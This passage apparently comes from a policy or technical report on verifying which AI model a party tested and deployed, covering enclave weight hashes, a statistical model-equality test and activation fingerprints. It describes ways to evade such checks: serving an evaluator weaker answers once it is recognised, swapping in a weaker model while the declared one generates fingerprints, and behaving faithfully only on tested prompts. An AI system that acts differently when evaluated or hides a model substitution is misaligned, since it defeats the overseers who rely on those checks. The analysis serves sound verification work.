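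A could use the same technique to deceive an evaluator. A detector that can recognise a distiller could probably recognise an evaluator too, and A could then give that evaluator weaker answers than other users receive. An agreement should therefore forbid code in the enclave that changes sampling according to who is asking or what the task is about.

### Confirming that B tested the right model

In an enclave, a hash of the weights shows whether A loaded the model it declared. This works even if the outputs are perturbed, because ADS and PoE leave the weights unchanged. The hash does not show that A uses the same model elsewhere. Beers and Toner mention safeguards against replacing an audited model with an unaudited one, but only as a possible future feature.

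Schnabl and colleagues' design would extend the check to later use. The model would answer users from inside an enclave, which would compare the model's hash with the one in the audit record and run the model only if the two matched. A would therefore have to use enclaves for its ordinary work. *Beyond Training* reports that no company yet sells a service that certifies the input, model and computing environment behind each output. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' hidden reasoning, but those signatures do not cover the whole process.

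Without such certificates, B could compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only responses from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under suspicion. It compares them using

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_P')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q,y_Q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_Q)$$

where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two responses from the trusted copy, $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the service, and $k$ measures how many positions hold the same token. If both sources produce the same distribution, the terms cancel. If the service's responses resemble one another more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the result is positive.

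The test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time when given about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta released.

Perturbation would make this test hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues did not try ADS, but the test detected a watermark that also shifts token probabilities, so it would probably flag the right model if A had perturbed its outputs. B could not rely on the size of the difference to tell whether A had altered the outputs or replaced the model, because Llama-3 8B as served by Perplexity was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The differences were also only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks, so B could not use them to correct the score.

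B could ask for a trusted sample with the same perturbation, but this might make a substitution harder to detect. Under PoE with a proxy share of 0.65, the proxy has most of the weight in every output, so two different teachers combined with the same proxy would probably produce more similar text than they would alone.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that passing does not certify that a service is faithful. The result covers only the prompts tested, so A could use the right model for those prompts and a different one for others.

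Karvonen and colleagues also developed a check that compares short numerical fingerprints of a model's internal activity. It can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it does not verify how the provider chose those tokens. A provider could run the declared model over text from any source and obtain a perfect fingerprint. A company using a cheaper model to save money would gain little from this, because it would still have to run the expensive one. A state that wanted a low score would not mind the expense, and could have a weaker model write the answers while the declared model produced the fingerprints. Rerunning the sampling with the agreed seed would expose the substitution.

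All these checks concern a model A has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres, and for undeclared work in known ones, as separate tasks, and note that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. B could confirm that A had tested and deployed the same model and still miss a stronger one A had trained in secret.
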